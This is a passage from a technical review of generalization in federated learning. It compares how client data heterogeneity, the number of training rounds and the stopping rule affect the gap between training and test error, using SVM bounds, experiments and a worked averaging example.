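Kavian and colleagues also study a single round. Each of $K$ clients trains a support vector machine (SVM) on $n$ examples, and the server averages the clients' weights. An SVM is a linear classifier trained to keep both classes far from its boundary. With weights $w$, it labels an input $x$ by the sign of the score $w \cdot x$.

The setup keeps the test distribution fixed while the clients' data change. There are $M$ distributions, each with inputs in its own ball of radius $\rho$. In the most heterogeneous setting, each client draws from one ball. In milder settings, each client draws from two neighbouring balls, then three, until every client draws from all $M$. The mixing weights keep the average of the clients' distributions the same throughout. With two clients and two balls, for example, either each client has its own ball or both sample an even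 mix of the two, and the test data are that even mix in both cases.

Ignoring constants, the bound on the expected gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k=1}^K\left[\left(\frac{\rho_k}{K\theta}\right)^2 \log(nK)\,\log\max\!\Big(3,\frac{K\theta}{\rho_k}\Big) + \log\max\!\Big(1,\frac{4n\|b_k\|}{K\theta}\Big)\right]}.$$

The radius $\rho_k$ is $\rho$ plus the largest distance between the centres of client $k$'s balls, and $b_k$ is the weighted average of those centres. A training example counts as correct only if its score has the right sign and is at least $\theta$ from zero, while a test example counts as correct if its score has the right sign. The gap between test and training error under these rules, called the "margin gap", is therefore never larger than the ordinary gap in error rates.

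The radius appears in the bound because of how precisely the proof must describe each client's model. In outline:

1. As in the information bounds of the previous section, a model that reveals less about which examples it trained on has a smaller bound. A rounded version of the model reveals less.
2. Rounding changes the weights by some error $e$, and so changes the score of $x$ by $e \cdot x = e \cdot b_k + e \cdot (x - b_k)$.
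3. The part $e \cdot b_k$ is the same for all of the client's inputs. One extra number can correct it, which adds only a logarithm to the bound.
4. The part $e \cdot (x-b_k)$ varies between inputs, and its size is at most the length of $e$ times the radius of the client's region. If the region is small, the proof can round more coarsely without changing the predictions much.
5. Averaging divides each client's rounding error by $K$, which is why $K$ appears next to $\theta$.

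A client that samples from several balls must cover a wider region with the same $n$ examples, so its term in the bound is larger. In an example with two clients, $n = 1{,}000$, $\theta = \rho = 1$, and ball centres at distances 0.2 and 0.6 from the origin in the same direction, the bound is 0.093 if each client samples from its own ball and 0.104 if both clients sample from both balls. These values set the unspecified constants to 1.

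The radius matters less with many clients, because its term is divided by $K^2$ and the other logarithm isn't. With 48 clients and six balls of radius 1, spaced 1 apart along a line from the origin, the bound is 0.067 in the heterogeneous case and 0.075 in the homogeneous one. The radius term contributes only 0.02 of the average bracket of 4.5 in the heterogeneous case, and 0.35 of 5.7 in the homogeneous one. The rest of the bracket depends on where the balls lie. The experiments matter more than the theorem, because the real constants could change this balance and a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller gap.

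### Experiments with a fixed number of rounds

All of these experiments used two clients and two classes. The table describes the most heterogeneous setting in each experiment. In the least heterogeneous setting, both clients had the same mix of classes.

| Task | Client 1 | Client 2 | Training | Gap as clients differ more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points in 100 dimensions | one ball | another ball | SVM, one round | smaller |
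| Telling digit 1 from 6 | noisy images | clean images | SVM, one round | smaller |
| Odd or even digit | digits 4 to 7 | digits 0 to 3 | neural network, one round | smaller |
| Telling digit 6 from 9 | one class | the other class | neural network, 300 rounds | smaller |
| Two classes of CIFAR-10 | one class | the other class | neural network, 150 rounds | smaller |

In the parity task, each client had as many odd digits as even ones, so there was no label skew. Each digit had the same label at both clients, so the clients differed only in their inputs. A parameter $\beta$ set the share of digits 0 to 3 that client 1 received, from 0 (no overlap) to 0.5 (the same mix). The clients trained for 200 passes over their data before the server averaged the two networks.

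The theorem does not cover the label-skew tasks, which use neural networks and many rounds. Client 1 received a share $\alpha$ of one class and $1-\alpha$ of the other, and client 2 received the rest. Training ran for the same number of rounds at every $\alpha$, enough to bring the training loss below a small threshold each time. The gap was smallest when each client had a single class.

Kavian and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 to 300 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the ball theory can't fully explain the parity and label-skew results. In those tasks, the two clients together held the same training images at every level of heterogeneity, so the gap changed only because dividing the images differently changed the training. One plausible reason is that an average of two models trained on different data fits the training set less closely.

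### The effect of more rounds

Kavian and colleagues then reran the label-skew task, but stopped training when the training error fell to 5% or 10%, or after 300 rounds. (The paper gives the dataset as MNIST in the main text and CIFAR-10 in the appendix.) This time the gap grew with the skew, as Sun and colleagues had found. Skewed clients needed more rounds to reach the same training error, and at a fixed skew of $\alpha = 0.2$ the gap rose with the number of rounds. Kavian and colleagues conclude that Sun and colleagues' result can't be attributed to heterogeneity alone, because the more skewed runs also trained for longer.

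They rely on *Lessons from Generalization Error Analysis of Federated Learning*, by Sefidgaran, Chor and colleagues, for the effect of rounds. In *More Communication Does Not Result in Smaller Generalization Error in Federated Learning*, Chor, Sefidgaran and Zaidi (2023) had already proved a bound on generalization error that grows with the number of rounds $R$. They suggested tuning $R$ because the empirical risk usually falls with more rounds.

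Sefidgaran and colleagues keep each client's data and total number of gradient steps fixed. Each client splits its data into $R$ parts and uses one part per round, so the server averages more often when $R$ is larger. For averaged SVMs, their bound depends on how strongly local training pulls together two models that start at different points. If each round multiplies the distance between them by $q < 1$, the effect of a change made in an early round mostly fades by the end. When $q = 1$, nothing fades and the bound grows as $\sqrt R$, so it is ten times as large with 100 rounds as with one. When $q = 0.9$, with ten clients and a margin equal to the largest input length, the bound never exceeds about 2.5 times its one-round value.

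In their experiment with SVMs on MNIST, clients had 100 examples each. The gap grew with $R$ for 10, 20 and 50 clients, and the population risk barely fell after five rounds, although the empirical risk kept falling. With ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the population risk was lowest at about 100 rounds and then began to rise.

This evidence only partly applies to the dispute. Sefidgaran and colleagues varied how often the server averaged but kept the total amount of training fixed. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, skewed clients trained for longer, which can widen the gap through ordinary overfitting. Sefidgaran and colleagues also extend their bound to clients that reuse their data in later rounds. Each extra pass adds a term for the information the model contains about the data, and they expect the later terms to be small but don't prove it. The measurement at $\alpha = 0.2$ therefore supports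 Kavian and colleagues' explanation more directly.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Kavian and colleagues call it fair to use the same number of rounds at every level of skew. This compares models under a fixed communication budget, but their training error can differ, and skew usually raises it. Stopping at the same training error instead shows how well a model generalizes once it fits the data to a given degree.

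The two rules can give opposite answers about the same models. Suppose that clients with evenly mixed data and clients with skewed data produce these error rates:

| | Mixed data, 50 rounds | Mixed data, 150 rounds | Skewed data, 150 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Test error | 11% | 11% | 13% |
| Gap | 6 points | 10 points | 8 points |

Skew narrows the gap from 10 points to 8 when compared at 150 rounds, but widens it from 6 points to 8 when compared at a training error of 5%. The skewed clients have higher test error in both comparisons.

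Kavian and colleagues criticize comparing gaps at equal training error because it amounts to comparing test errors. Sun and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that heterogeneity itself widens the gap. It is better evidence that clients with skewed data end up with a worse model when both federations stop at the same training loss, which still matters because users care about test error.

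Neither rule lets each federation train as well as it can. Because the population risk can rise after some number of rounds, a better comparison would use held-out data to choose the number of rounds and the step size for each level of skew. It would then report training and test risk as well as the gap. It should also keep the test distribution and the total amount of data the same across levels of skew, as Kavian and colleagues do.

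Later work hasn't run this comparison. Filatrella and colleagues come closest to a reply. They cite the finding that the gap is smaller when clients differ more, and they criticize the earlier proof for making too little use of the structure of federated learning, but they don't test the finding. In contrast, the bound by Yang and colleagues grows with heterogeneity, although it has the problems described earlier.

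### A smaller gap can come with a worse model

Kavian and colleagues state that they are not claiming heterogeneity lowers the population risk in general, because the empirical risk may rise by more than the gap falls. They illustrate this with a synthetic experiment.

A smaller gap means a better model if the training error is close to zero in both settings, because the gap then roughly equals the population risk. The label-skew experiments come near this case, since the training loss was small at every level of skew. Whether it was small enough depends on how the remaining differences in training error compare with the differences in the gap. If the mixed clients had a training error of 0% and the skewed ones 3%, a gap 2 points smaller would still leave the skewed clients with a test error 1 point higher.

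### One gap narrows and another opens

The averaging example has no client drift, because the trained model is always the average of all the data points. It therefore shows the effect of sampling alone. There are ten clients with 100 points each, and the variance is 1 both between and within clients. Heterogeneity can be removed in two ways. Each client could draw from the mixture of the ten clients' distributions, or each could draw from the whole population of possible clients. The expected losses are:

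| Where each client's 100 points come from | Training points | New points, participating clients | New points, unseen clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own distribution | 1.8990 | 1.9010 | 2.1010 |
| The mixture of the ten clients | 1.8981 | 1.9019 | 2.1019 |
| The whole population | 1.9980 | 2.0020 | 2.0020 |

The out-of-sample gap is 0.002 when each client draws from its own distribution and 0.0038 when every client draws from the mixture. The gap is twice the variance divided by 1,000, and the mixture has a variance of about 1.9 instead of 1 because it includes the differences between the ten clients. When clients differ, the federation always gets exactly 100 points from each of the ten distributions, whereas drawing from the mixture makes those numbers random, which adds noise to the average. Survey statisticians reduce noise in the same way with stratified sampling, in which they fix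 the number of people to interview in each region.

Heterogeneity raises the training loss by 0.0009 and narrows the gap by 0.0018, so the loss on new data from participating clients falls by 0.0009. A model with client drift would have a larger increase in training loss, which could easily cancel this small gain.

Gholami and Seferoglu's bound rises from about 0.0055 when every client draws from the mixture to 0.027 when each has its own distribution, while the true gap falls from 0.0038 to 0.002. The quantity $\delta_k$ grows because the averaged model fits each client worse than the client's own model does, but in this example the poor fit affects training and test loss equally.

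For unseen clients, the comparison reverses, and heterogeneity widens the gap. If every client drew from the whole population, there would be no participation gap, and the total gap would be 0.004. With ten clients that each have their own distribution, there is a participation gap of 0.2, and the total is 0.202. Having all ten clients draw from the mixture of their distributions doesn't help, because that mixture still differs from the population's distribution.

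To see how the two gaps trade off, hold the total variance at 2 and let $s_1$ be the part of it that lies between clients. The total gap is then

$$\frac{2(2-s_1)}{Kn} + \frac{2s_1}{K}.$$

With these numbers, raising $s_1$ by 1 lowers the out-of-sample gap by 0.002 and raises the participation gap by 0.2, which is $n = 100$ times as much. Kavian and colleagues' theory treats the clients as fixed, so it covers only the out-of-sample gap.
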